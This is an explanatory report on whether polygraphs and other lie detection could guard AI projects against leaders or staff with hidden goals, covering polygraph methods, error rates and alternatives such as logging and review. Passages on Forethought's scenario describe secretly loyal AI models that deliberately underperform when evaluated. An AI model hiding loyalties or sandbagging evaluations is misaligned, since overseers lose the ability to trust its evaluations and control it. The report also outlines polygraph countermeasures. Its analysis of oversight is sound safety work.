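# Lie detection as a safeguard for AI projects, and why polygraph tests fall short

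## Why an AI project might test its own people for deception

Lie detection is the attempt to judge from a person's body, voice, words or brain activity whether they are telling the truth. The best-known instrument, the polygraph, records breathing, skin conductance, blood pressure and pulse while someone answers questions. Governments use polygraphs to investigate leaks and to vet people who handle secrets. Some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested also testing the people who build the most powerful AI systems, in case one of them means to misuse what they build.

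In this report, an *AI project* is any organisation, private or governmental, that builds frontier AI systems (the most capable of their time), including its leaders, staff and contractors. Whoever controls an AI system far more capable than any human expert could use it for private ends that outsiders cannot see. A founder who intends to keep the benefits would hire the same engineers, seek the same investors and give much the same speeches as one who intends to share them with everyone. A *hidden goal* is an aim that a person conceals, such as seizing control of an AI system or serving another state.

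### An early version of the argument

One early statement of the case is *The Need for Human Friendliness*, which the user Elithrion posted in about 2013 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. People on the forum used "friendly AI" to mean an AI that reliably acts on good human values. They mostly worried about how to build one, while Elithrion worried about the people who would build it.

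Suppose that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, works out how to build a provably friendly AI before anyone else can build a dangerous one. A year and a half later, its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has become "god-emperor" of everything humanity could ever reach, with the other senior researchers as ministers. Elithrion guessed that if a project did succeed on that scale, the chance of this type of outcome would be around 15%. The guess does not cover how likely any project is to succeed.

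Four premises lead to the figure. Nobody knows what is going on inside another person's head. Many or most people are selfish. Someone who looks altruistic will draw more support than someone who sets out openly to take over the world. And people can probably act well enough to keep up the appearance, since spies seem to manage it. Elithrion treats these as reasonably independent, assigns them probabilities and multiplies:

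1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

That is close enough to 15%, but Elithrion admits in a footnote to having probably picked the numbers largely to justify the guess.

So the arithmetic is almost no evidence for the true figure. It would be flawed even if its inputs were honest estimates. Plenty of people are selfish without wanting to rule the world, and the argument has no premise linking the two. (The numbering in the post jumps from 3 to 5, so a step may be missing.) Independence is also doubtful, because someone with very large ambitions may have had more practice at hiding them. And the people who run an AI project are not a random sample of humanity, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

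Elithrion has a better argument that doesn't rely on numbers. Writers on AI had already suggested that a friendly and an unfriendly AI might look alike while gaining power, since both would take the same early steps and only later act on their different aims. Elithrion reasons that the more effectively a person pursues goals, the more that person's conduct should resemble such an AI's. Good behaviour while gaining power is then weak evidence of good intentions, because a capable schemer would behave well too. This is the main reason to want a test that measures something other than conduct.

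Elithrion didn't think any of this was urgent. Elithrion's reasons were that selfish and altruistic developers must do nearly the same technical work to keep an AI from pursuing something worthless, and that a world under Yudkowsky would probably still be better than the status quo. Elithrion used Yudkowsky only as the most convenient example, and thought most of the points applied equally, or more strongly, to anyone working on AI of human-level generality.

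Elithrion expected that inspecting the finished AI would fail as a safeguard. The team would contain enough talented programmers to hide whatever they wanted, and inspectors might have no way to stop the team from changing a few key parts at the last moment and launching. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A dishonest team could make a tiny change to this design so that the AI acted on the volition of the team's members instead of humanity's.

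A commenter on the post added that much of what makes an AI friendly would be learned and stored in the AI's own internal form, so an inspector would have to trust whatever tool translated it. The commenter did not think outside checking was completely hopeless, since honest developers would need to be able to read the AI's goals themselves. Today's systems fit that description because they learn their behaviour from enormous datasets instead of following rules written by their developers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that someone who tampers with the data may leave no obvious traces in the finished model.

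If inspecting the product is not enough, that leaves the people. Elithrion offered three remedies, all of them "off-hand":

- Extreme transparency. The main researchers would wear microphones and cameras, and a hundred volunteers would go over every minute of the recordings every day, which would make a long deception much harder to act out.
- Very good lie detection, which would go straight for what is in people's minds.
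- Some organisational solution. Elithrion was not sure what it would look like, but one possibility was a very large core team whose members check each other's work, so that a conspiracy is harder to arrange.

Commenters soon objected to the first and last of these suggestions. One pointed out that anyone trying to build a friendly AI is also trying to build an extremely powerful weapon, so full transparency would make a government more likely to step in. Another joked that people would come to call the hundred volunteers the hundred Grand Moffs, after the regional governors of the *Star Wars* empire, meaning that the watchers might join the plot, though somebody else doubted that a conspiracy of that size could avoid leaking. A further suggestion was for several teams to build AIs at the same time and switch nothing on until every team thought it safe, but its proposer immediately noted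 that most teams might blindly accept the work of the most competent one.

Elithrion wrote that the lie detection technology of the time was "likely to be inadequate", though much better technology might exist by the time anyone needed it. Elithrion cautioned that even then, if a person had rehearsed a false set of goals for decades, their answers might no longer register as lies.

### Why people take the worry seriously now

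Elithrion's emperor was partly a joke, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long report from the research organisation Forethought, is a serious study of how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy.

Ordinary coups need people to cooperate. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this need for cooperation. An institution's leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Somebody could build systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the institution while working for one person. Or a few people could keep for themselves the systems best at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. In April 2025, Forethought noted that all three would require AI much more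 capable than the systems of that date, but that many researchers and industry leaders found such AI plausible within five or ten years.

Forethought thinks the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from the leaders of AI projects. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation then does the same to the next, until secretly loyal systems are deployed in the army. No other person has to know. The leaders might also be able to hide how capable their systems are. When Forethought wrote, no rule required a company to disclose what its internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform when outsiders evaluated it.

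A large team whose members check each other's work protects against a conspiracy only while the team consists of people. As a project hands more of its research to AI systems, fewer people remain who might notice a conspiracy and object.

Forethought recommends that developers adopt safeguards on systems and access. These include rules that forbid an AI to help with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, computer security that holds even against senior executives, and sharing the strongest capabilities among several independent parties. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while gaining power, but maintains that they would still reduce the risk substantially. A reliable test of the leader's intentions, if one existed, would help with that weakness.

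The notes to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Forethought's Tom Davidson, give a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. This figure and Elithrion's 15% answer different questions. Elithrion assumed that one project had already won and asked about its leaders, while Davidson's subject includes any powerful individual who uses AI to seize political control, and doesn't assume a winner. Both figures are judgements and aren't based on counted cases.

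Some leaders of AI projects have voiced a version of this concern themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in January 2026 that ranked AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments and called for a lot of scrutiny of how they are run, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the amount of power concentrating in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". By Elithrion's reasoning, such statements cannot solve the problem, since sincere and insincere leaders would both have reason to make them.

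### Four things a test might look for

"Testing for deception" could mean several rather different jobs, with different people in the chair.

The most familiar reason to test staff is to find out who did something. If somebody has passed a document to a reporter or copied a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), investigators can test the people who had access. Aftergood (2012) recalls in *Polygraphs and Leaks* that President Reagan responded to a run of leaks in 1983 by directing the use of polygraphs in leak investigations, and that the US Director of National Intelligence had just turned to the same measure in 2012. The answer to a question about a past act is already fixed, and other evidence may eventually confirm it.

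A test might instead look for a present loyalty to an outside party, usually a foreign state. Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats to the integrity of AI systems, alongside nation-states, terrorist organisations and AI agents with goals of their own. The American government has recently become very interested in the risk of foreign loyalties. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the department's notice had listed "personnel vetting" among the kinds of help that agencies might offer AI companies.

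A proposal in Just Security would match scrutiny to the damage a person could do. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their status and of government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or who evaluate models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would face a closer look at their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest look. Such vetting relies on travel, contacts, finances and questionnaires. Lie detector tests would be an addition to it, and they would have to cover many people. By one estimate cited in Just Security, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Citizens can also serve another state, so a project serious about loyalty would have to test everyone with sensitive access.

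To detect a plan to seize control, a project would need to test the people Forethought worries about: executives, senior officials who oversee the project, and perhaps the few engineers who could alter a model without anyone else noticing. But a test can't detect a plan that nobody has formed yet, and Forethought suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only once a clear opportunity appears. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, the head of a US government project comes to fear that the Pentagon will weaponise the technology, and only then decides to make all future systems secretly loyal. An examiner who tested him on the day of his appointment would have found no such plan.

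Finally, a project might test whether its chief executive, or the official in charge if it is a government project, sincerely means to keep a promise, such as to share control of a powerful system or to stop work if it turns dangerous. In *Not a Paper*, a mock research paper about whether the heads of AI companies are capable of scheming, LawrenceC calls the underlying problem "executive misalignment", meaning that the chief executive has different incentives and goals from those of the board, or of humanity. The joke borrows the language researchers use for untrustworthy AI models, and it works because the situations are similar. But even a perfect test could only show what a leader intends today, and a leader who passes it honestly could feel differently in three years.

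Governments have mostly wanted lie detectors to help with leaks and loyalty. The case of Elithrion's emperor instead involves a concealed plan and an insincere promise, so evidence that a test can find leakers is not yet evidence that it could find someone like the emperor.

### How a test can be wrong

A lie detection test's *sensitivity* is the share of deceptive people it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of truthful people it flags. With any given method, an examiner can usually raise sensitivity by treating weaker reactions as suspicious, but this also raises the false positive rate.

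How likely a flagged person is to be lying depends on both figures and on the *base rate*, the share of people tested who are lying about the matter at issue.

*Screening* means testing many people when there is no known incident and no particular suspect. Suppose a project screens 100 staff, one of whom secretly works for another state, using a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The test will miss the spy one time in five, and it will flag about ten of the 99 honest people. The security office will end up with about ten or eleven names, at most one of which is the spy's.

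Now suppose that a file has leaked and that the leaker is one of the only five people who could have opened it. The same test still flags the guilty person four times in five, but only four innocent people can be flagged by mistake, so on average about two flags in three will fall on the leaker. The test is no more accurate than before, but the base rate has risen from one in a hundred to one in five. This is a *specific-incident test*, which examiners give after a known event to people already under some suspicion.

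Elithrion's figure of 0.2 is the same one-in-five chance as in the case of the leaked file. If a fifth of victorious AI leaders did harbour such a plan, a flag against one of them would be equally strong evidence. But Elithrion chose the inputs to fit the answer, and nobody has better ones. An investigator with a leaked file at least knows that somebody leaked it, while someone screening a whole project for spies or people planning to seize power does not know whether there are any.

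## How a polygraph examination works, and the case for using it now

A polygraph records changes in a person's body, and an examiner interprets them. Practitioners claim that certain bodily reactions tend to be stronger when people lie, not that the instrument measures lying directly, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The US Department of Energy requested this scientific review while it was giving polygraph tests to staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

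The review distinguishes the polygraph *test*, when the sensors are running, from the *examination*, which also includes interviews before and after. At the Energy Department, a test took four to seven minutes, and an examiner might run several. The whole examination averaged about two and a half hours, even when nothing suspicious came up. Other agencies' procedures differ somewhat, but the department is a useful example for an AI project because it was also worried about highly skilled technical staff with access to dangerous knowledge.

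### The interview before the test

The examiner first obtains the examinee's consent and explains how the instrument works. They then go through every question together, and the examinee answers each one before the recording starts, so nothing in the test should come as a surprise. This interview can last from half an hour to two hours or more. It is done partly to make sure that both people understand the questions the same way.

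Another is to convince the examinee that lying won't work. The examiner may ask the person to pick a number between three and seven and then, with the sensors attached, to deny picking each number in turn. Afterwards the examiner points to the reaction that gave the lie away. According to the National Center for Credibility Assessment's *Federal Examiner Handbook* (2006), the manual for American government examiners, the main purpose of this demonstration is to assure the examinee that the process works. The National Research Council notes that some examiners deceive the examinee during the demonstration.

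Meanwhile, the examiner gathers material for some of the questions and forms an opinion of the person. That opinion can affect how the examiner conducts the test and reads the results.

### What the sensors record

Two flexible tubes, one around the chest and one around the abdomen, record breathing. Metal plates on two fingers measure how well the skin conducts a small electric current, which depends on sweat gland activity. A medical cuff on the upper arm tracks blood pressure and pulse. The graph of all these signals is called the *chart*. At the Energy Department, a supervisor watched each test remotely, and a video showed the examinee's face beside the signals.

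Researchers have long regarded skin conductance as the most sensitive and reliable of these signals (Synnott, Dietzel and Ioannou, 2015, *A review of the polygraph*), though it sometimes changes for no apparent reason, and more often in some people than in others. Breathing is the easiest signal to control, and because a sharp breath reliably changes skin conductance, a person can use breathing to distort that signal too. Anything a person does on purpose to distort a test's result is called a *countermeasure*. Tensing the muscles is another example, and some examiners put movement sensors in the chair partly to detect it.

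No reaction on the chart is unique to lying. Fear, effort or the expectation of a threat can raise the pulse and blood pressure. A strong reaction to "Did you leak the file?" therefore means little by itself, and the examiner has to compare it with something.

### The comparison question test

Most examiners use the *comparison question test*, which compares reactions to questions about the matter at issue with reactions to questions meant to worry honest people. A typical series has 10 to 12 questions and takes about five minutes, according to Heo and Hwang's *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (2025). The examinee may answer only "yes" or "no", and the examiner usually runs through the series more than once.

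Suppose that someone has copied the weights of an unreleased model from a company's servers, and that investigators are testing an engineer who had access to them. The examiner might include questions like these, which are invented:

| Type | Question | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Is today Wednesday? | Absorbs the reaction that any first question causes |
| Comparison | Before you joined this company, did you ever copy anything you weren't supposed to? | Gives an honest person something to worry about |
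| Relevant | Did you copy those weights? | Direct involvement |
| Comparison | Before this year, did you ever pass on something that you had promised to keep secret? | Gives an honest person something to worry about |
| Relevant | Did you help anyone to copy those weights? | Indirect involvement |
| Neutral | Are the lights on in this room? | Lets the person settle |
| Comparison | Before you joined this company, did you ever lie to someone who trusted you? | Gives an honest person something to worry about |
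| Relevant | Do you know who copied those weights? | Guilty knowledge |

*Question Formulation* (2009), an article in the journal *Polygraph*, advises examiners to avoid emotional words, which is why the relevant questions use "copy" instead of "steal". It also advises them to ask separately about direct involvement, secondary involvement, guilty knowledge and facts that connect the person to the evidence. Under the federal manual, a comparison question of this type should resemble the relevant question and cover as much of the person's life as possible, but differ from it in time, place or category. Without the words "before you joined this company", the leaker could be thinking about the leak while answering the comparison question.

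Nearly everyone has copied something they shouldn't have, such as a film or a friend's homework, but during the first interview the examiner leads the engineer to deny it. An innocent engineer is then telling the truth about the weights but is probably lying, or at least unsure, about the past, so the examiner expects a stronger reaction to the comparison questions. An engineer who took the weights has a much bigger lie to worry about, so the examiner expects a stronger reaction to the relevant questions.

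Neutral questions can't serve this purpose because, as Heo and Hwang point out, both honest and deceptive people react more to the relevant questions than to neutral ones. The oldest polygraph format nevertheless relied on that contrast. Polygraph researchers generally considered this format outdated by 2003, though the National Security Agency was still using it to screen people.

The comparison question test assumes that an innocent engineer will be more troubled by an old misdeed than by an accusation that could end a career, which is a strong assumption. The examiner also has to choose the comparison questions well. If they are too mild, innocent people will look guilty, and if they are too upsetting, a guilty person may look innocent.

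In a variant called the directed-lie test, the examiner tells the examinee to lie when answering the comparison questions. For example, the National Research Council describes a question about whether the person ever lied before the age of 20, to which the examinee must answer "no". This variant depends less on the examiner's skill and is easier to standardise, but it isn't obvious why an innocent person should react more to a lie told on instruction than to a real accusation.

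### Scoring the chart and the interview afterwards

To score a chart by hand, the examiner compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a nearby comparison question, one signal at a time. The score is positive if the comparison question produced the bigger reaction and negative if the relevant question did. On a seven-point scale, scores run from +3 to −3 depending on the size of the difference, while a three-point scale allows only +1, 0 and −1. With three relevant questions, three signals and three runs through the series, the examiner would add up 27 scores. A clearly negative total counts as a sign of deception, a clearly positive one counts as a sign of truthfulness, and anything in between is "no opinion".

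Someone has to decide how negative a score must be to indicate deception, and people who read the same charts can disagree widely. In a 1981 experiment that the National Research Council describes, six interpreters rated how confident they were that each of 30 people was guilty. If all six had used the same cutoff on the rating scale, the most cautious would have wrongly flagged 27% of the innocent people and the least cautious 76%.

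Software can at least apply the same rule to every chart. Older programs such as PolyScore, from Johns Hopkins University, measure selected features of the signals and combine them with a statistical formula. Heo and Hwang's program uses a neural network, which learns from recorded examples. It estimates the probability of a lie for each pair of comparison and relevant questions, then adds up the results. But no program can correct for a badly chosen question or a clumsy first interview, because these change the reactions that the program scores.

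If the chart shows a strong reaction to a relevant question, the examiner asks about it, and might remark that the person seems to be having a problem with a certain topic and invite an explanation. If the person misunderstood the question, the examiner rewords it and tests again. Under the federal manual, the examiner may also run a "breakdown test", which divides one troublesome issue into several narrower questions, and this final phase may include interrogation.

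The result of an examination therefore depends partly on the interrogator's skill. John Reid, who developed the comparison question test, readily admitted this. When critics complained that the polygraph lacked scientific support, he and a colleague replied in 1977 that the examiner was the real lie detector, according to Synnott and colleagues.

### How screening differs

The engineer in the example faced questions about particular weights that were known to be missing. Screening doesn't start from a known incident, so the examiner has to ask about broad categories of conduct. The Energy Department's examinations covered espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorised contacts with foreigners, and deliberate damage to government or defence systems. A typical question was "Have you disclosed classified information to any unauthorized person?" The department normally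 began with a directed-lie test that covered several of these topics, and followed up any significant reaction with more questions or a narrower test. Some other agencies also ask about serious crime, illegal drugs and lies on official forms.

Broad questions are harder to answer honestly. An AI project might ask, "Have you ever given confidential information about a model to anyone outside the project?" Two engineers may each have complained to a spouse about a failed training run, but one has forgotten it and the other is unsure whether it counts. Both might answer "no", but only the second is likely to react. The National Research Council expects this ambiguity to make screening less accurate than specific-incident testing. The ambiguity also makes accuracy hard to measure, because often nobody can establish whether the "no" was true.

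Screening job applicants requires a further inference. The employer wants to know whether the applicant will betray the organisation later, but the examiner can ask only about past acts, which may be of a quite different kind. The review found no plausible theory connecting, for example, past drug use with a future leak of secrets. Switching to a concealed information test doesn't avoid these problems. That test checks whether a person recognises a detail that only someone involved would know, and ordinary screening offers no such detail.

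### Who uses polygraphs

The US government uses polygraphs heavily. In 2003, the agencies that screened people with them included the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Secret Service and the Energy Department, and most American police departments tested applicants. The number of federal polygraph programmes of all kinds grew from 14 in the 1990s to 25 by 2011, according to the preface to the federal manual. However, a 1988 law sharply restricts polygraph tests by private employers.

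President Reagan issued a directive in 1983 allowing polygraph tests in leak investigations, but withdrew it in less than three months after protests and a sceptical review by Congress's technology office. In February 2015, a new policy again authorised American intelligence agencies to test staff about leaks. Synnott and colleagues expected it to increase the number of examinations significantly.

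The Pentagon has been testing people for the same reason. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported in September 2026 that investigators were looking for the sources of leaks to journalists. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, has about 1,500 to 2,000 people, according to *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so investigators had tested around 3% of them. Although this is a leak investigation, its base rate may be low, as in screening. If one of the 50 was the leaker, the base rate was only 2%, compared with 20% when five people could have opened a missing file.

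The Pentagon tests concern military staff, not people who build AI, but an AI project that suffered a series of leaks could easily have as many suspects.

In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) called polygraph tests "more theater than fact" and wrote that 27 years at the CIA had left him wary of the certainty they can appear to convey.

### Better than a hunch

Many counterintelligence officials consider the polygraph their most valuable method for identifying spies and saboteurs when they lack direct evidence. Part of their case is that people are very bad at spotting lies without help. Research that Synnott and colleagues cite found that people judge correctly 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and that experienced criminal investigators do no better than anyone else.

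The National Research Council concluded that, in people with no training in countermeasures, specific-incident polygraph tests separate lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". An AI company with a known leak and a handful of suspects could reasonably prefer such a test to a manager's intuition.

But intuition is a weak standard of comparison. The company would also have access logs, messages and travel records, and it ought to ask whether the polygraph adds anything to those. In 2003 there was essentially no evidence on whether it did. The review also did not extend its favourable conclusion to screening, because all the studies of acceptable quality involved specific incidents.

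### Admissions

Security agencies put at least as much weight on what people confess. In 2000, the Defense Department described a group of cases in which counterintelligence examinations had uncovered significant information that security professionals had missed, even though they had already interviewed everyone involved and investigated them by other means. A 2001 department report covered 8,784 such examinations, in which 290 people, about 3%, showed significant reactions, gave substantive information, or both.

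The National Research Council heard many such stories and didn't doubt them. Other evidence had later confirmed many of the admissions. Even a minor admission can be useful, because a foreign government can't blackmail an employee over a lapse the employer already knows about.

However, an admission doesn't show that the chart detected a lie. The Defense Department wrote that in most of its cases the information came out "in discussion with the examiner". An examinee who believes the machine works may confess before the sensors are attached.

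Psychologists have tested this with fake lie detectors. In a 1978 experiment, researchers arranged for students to receive advance information about how to respond to a classroom test, then asked whether they had received any. Thirteen of 20 students admitted it when connected to a machine that did nothing, compared with one of 20 without the machine. The study was small, and the students had little to lose by confessing compared with a spy. Still, the effect was large. The National Research Council found no evidence that real polygraphs draw out confessions any more readily than fake ones.

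A fairly simple experiment could settle whether the chart helps produce true admissions. Some examinees would have a genuine polygraph examination. For the others, the equipment would display somebody else's chart, without their knowledge or their examiners'. If both groups made equally many true admissions, reading the examinee's own chart would have contributed nothing. The review proposed this comparison but found no one who had tried it. The agencies' own files couldn't be used to answer the question either, because the agencies didn't separate admissions made during the opening interview from those made after the examiner had correctly picked out the question the examinee had lied about.

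An advocate might answer that none of this matters, because a project that gets a spy to confess with a useless polygraph has still caught a spy. I see no flaw in that argument for spies who believe the polygraph works.

Professional spies who know the test's limits have no reason to confess, though, and they are the spies a project should fear most. Pressure can also produce false confessions. In a 1991 study, researchers used a fake polygraph to show innocent people their supposedly strong reaction to a question about a minor theft, and 17% then confessed to the theft.

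### Deterrence

Polygraphs might also prevent betrayals that nobody would otherwise have detected. A disloyal person might avoid jobs that require a test, decide against leaking, or resign when a test is due. The National Research Council compares this to an alarm-company sticker in a window, which may deter burglars even if the house has no alarm.

The best-known story concerns John Walker, a retired US Navy officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. His handlers reportedly told him not to start spying until he reached the highest position that didn't require a polygraph test, to refuse any promotion beyond it, and to retire if promotion became compulsory. If the story is true, the polygraph kept Walker out of certain jobs but didn't stop him from spying. Similarly, an AI project that tested everyone with access to raw model weights might keep a spy away from the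 weights, but the spy would look for a useful position elsewhere in the project.

Beyond such stories, the evidence is indirect. Drug use in the US armed forces was lower after they introduced frequent random drug tests, and by the same reasoning random polygraph tests should deter people more than tests on a fixed schedule. But drug tests detect the drug itself, and disloyalty leaves no equivalent trace for a polygraph to detect. As of 2003, no research had directly examined whether polygraphs deter anyone.

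Deterrence also depends on people believing that the test works and that failing it has serious consequences. Some agencies flag very few people. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, it tested about 700 staff, and its director said that fewer than 1% had results that remained unresolved. A programme this lenient can still deter people who don't know how lenient it is. AI researchers are used to reading technical papers and checking error rates, so they may be harder to bluff than most people. The threat of a test can also put off honest applicants.

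### One layer among several

Few serious advocates want to rely on the polygraph alone. In 2002, after the Hanssen case, a commission led by the former FBI director William Webster recommended more polygraph screening at the bureau, concentrating on the staff who could do the most damage. It took no explicit position on whether the polygraph can detect lies. It also recommended that the bureau take no adverse action against anyone solely because of a polygraph result. The commission wanted the FBI to avoid repeating the experience of the CIA, which had once had several hundred unresolved cases, some of which left officers practically suspended for years.

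On this view, a flag is a reason to look more closely at someone's finances, contacts and computer use. The National Research Council agreed that any agency that insists on screening should treat a flag only as a trigger for further investigation. But it noted that doctors can usually follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, and that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph.

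Adding a polygraph test can make a project safer only if people who pass are still subject to the other safeguards. But the National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing the test clears a person of suspicion. Some agencies gave new employees who had passed a polygraph the same access to classified material as their colleagues before completing the background investigation. An AI project that gave access to model weights this way would be using the polygraph in place of a background check.

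## Three responses from those who find the polygraph inadequate

Many people who worry about the leaders and staff of AI projects think today's polygraph offers little protection against them, but they disagree about what to do instead. Some would closely monitor what people do instead of trying to find out what they intend. Some want scientists to build a detector that works. Others fear a working detector more than an unreliable one and want nobody to build it.

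### Watch the work

A hidden goal does little harm until somebody acts on it, and acting on it at an AI project takes several steps that other people could see.

Suppose a chief executive wants her company's next model to be secretly loyal to her. She has to get special examples into the training data or alter the training in some other way. The model then has to pass the company's tests, and somebody has to deploy it. She needs computing time and access to files, and unless she is an excellent engineer, she also needs help.

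Under Elithrion's scheme, a hundred volunteers would watch recordings from microphones and cameras, making it harder for a researcher to keep up a pretence. This is more feasible than it sounds, because each volunteer would have only one hour of recordings a day to watch if ten main researchers each worked ten hours a day. A commenter on *The Need for Human Friendliness* added that bribing all the volunteers would be impractical if the project readily accepted more of them.

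Instead of testing people, a project could record their work. Its computers would log every change to the training data, code and weights, and who made it. Nobody, including the chief executive, could edit the log. She could still lie about why she had added ten thousand unusual examples to the training data, but she couldn't hide that she had added them. The log would also need to cover instructions to AI systems, since Forethought's scenario for secret loyalties begins with a leader who replaces human colleagues with obedient AI.

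Logs may go unread, so a stricter rule is that no change takes effect until other people approve it. If 30 engineers are qualified to review changes, three of them are accomplices, and the company picks two reviewers at random for each change, the chance that both are accomplices is 3/30 × 2/29, or one in 145. The rule is worthless if the executive can choose the reviewers, because she can pick accomplices. An honest reviewer can block a change by asking what the examples are for and refusing if the answer makes no sense, without having to suspect a coup or be good at spotting lies.

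Rules like this force a plotter to recruit more people, any of whom might talk, which is roughly the reasoning behind Elithrion's very large team. If each accomplice independently had a 10% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody reported it would fall from 90% with one accomplice to about 12% with 20. The 10% is invented, and a careful plotter would approach close friends first, so the real chance of a report could be much lower.

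An accomplice who wants to come forward needs at least a contact outside the executive's chain of command, legal protection against dismissal, and a confidentiality agreement that makes an exception for serious danger. Advocacy groups have been asking Congress for whistleblower protections at AI companies. Such protections would also make recruiting accomplices riskier, because the executive can't know in advance which of the people she invites will report her.

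Dividing authority limits what any one person can do alone. One person might control training and another the release of models, while only the board could dismiss the head of safety. This partly addresses Elithrion's worry that a team might pass an inspection and then change a few key parts just before launch. Inspectors can compute a digital fingerprint of the model they approved, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Whoever controls the servers can then refuse to run a model whose fingerprint doesn't match.

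The commenter who proposed rival teams took this idea much further. Once every team had approved every other team's AI, the teams would switch on all the AIs, which would first compare goals. If any were incompatible, all the AIs would shut down. The commenter saw several problems with this, besides the danger that everyone would trust the most competent team. Splitting up a strong team makes success less likely. Separate teams might always produce slightly different goals, and then the AIs would shut down every time. While everyone waited, somebody else might switch on a dangerous AI.

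A determined chief executive might dismantle all these internal arrangements, so many people also want outside checks. An auditor examines how the company works, and might find a logged change that no reviewer had approved, or that the executive had recently exempted her own account from the rules. An evaluator examines the model, for example by checking whether it treats the executive's requests differently from identical requests by other people. But as another commenter on *The Need for Human Friendliness* pointed out, a project would have to trust these outsiders not to use what they learned to start a competing project.

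American governments have begun to ask for some of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a White House task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Leading AI companies have also made voluntary commitments to be more open. California, New York and Illinois have gone further and passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks (companies' plans for managing the risks of their models) and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers. Employees and outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework.

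By early December, members of Congress were discussing three serious bills on frontier AI. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

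If the executive in the example keeps her loyal model inside the company and uses it there, she never has to apply for a licence to release it. An evaluator who works on the premises and can see the log would have a better chance of noticing the model.

These safeguards can guard against plans that nobody has formed yet. A leader who is sincere when appointed but changes her mind three years later will still be subject to the same reviewers and the same log. The safeguards also apply to everyone, so nobody has to accuse an honest engineer of anything. And if a leader has promised to share control of a powerful system, an arrangement that prevents her from running it alone is better protection than proof that she meant the promise when she made it.

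Some sceptics of lie detection point out that powerful people already do bad things openly, announce bad intentions and get caught in lies, and often keep their positions. If nobody acts on the evidence already public, a machine that supplies more of it may not help much.

### Build a detector that works

The second response starts from a weakness of the first, which is that watching the work can expose a plot only after it has begun. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards along the way. A reliable lie detector might expose the plot before the leader had the power to remove any.

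The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris made a general case for such a detector in an essay for Edge, a website that had asked contributors which breakthroughs might change everything. He doesn't discuss AI projects. He argues that deception may be an even greater obstacle to human cooperation than violence, because lies sustain many other wrongs, from infidelity and fraud to terrorism and genocide. He thinks people could prevent much of this if lying became impossible when the truth really mattered.

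Harris separates lie detection from mind-reading. A lie detector only has to establish whether a person is describing their thoughts and memories honestly, which he expects to be much easier than extracting those private thoughts and memories without distortion. He thinks researchers will "almost surely" learn to detect lies, whether or not they ever learn to read thoughts.

Harris imagines that the technology will eventually be cheap and unobtrusive enough to install behind the wood panelling of every courtroom and boardroom. People would then pass in and out of "zones of obligatory candor". They already accept that they can't smoke or undress in a restaurant, and he believes most would feel no more deprived if they couldn't lie in a job interview or at a press conference. A chief executive who promised her board that she would stop work on a dangerous system would make that promise in such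 a zone.

The machines would not have to run all the time. Harris expects most of the benefit to come from everybody knowing that a detector will be there when the stakes are high. He thinks widespread belief in the technology would profoundly change the culture, whether or not it worked as well as people hoped. Defenders of the polygraph make a similar argument about deterrence, though Harris relies on the belief being largely true.

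He concedes that any detector will make errors and that these will raise ethical and legal problems, but he answers that courts make errors too. Societies imprison people for decades, and execute others, knowing that some of them must be innocent, and they rely on judges and jurors who are poor at recognising lies. Even a slight improvement on this would increase justice. He also doubts that fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen) will become a practical way to read minds, and he accepts that the physics of brain imaging may keep the equipment expensive and cumbersome. Even so, he considers it safe to say that lying about the most important matters will soon be practically impossible.

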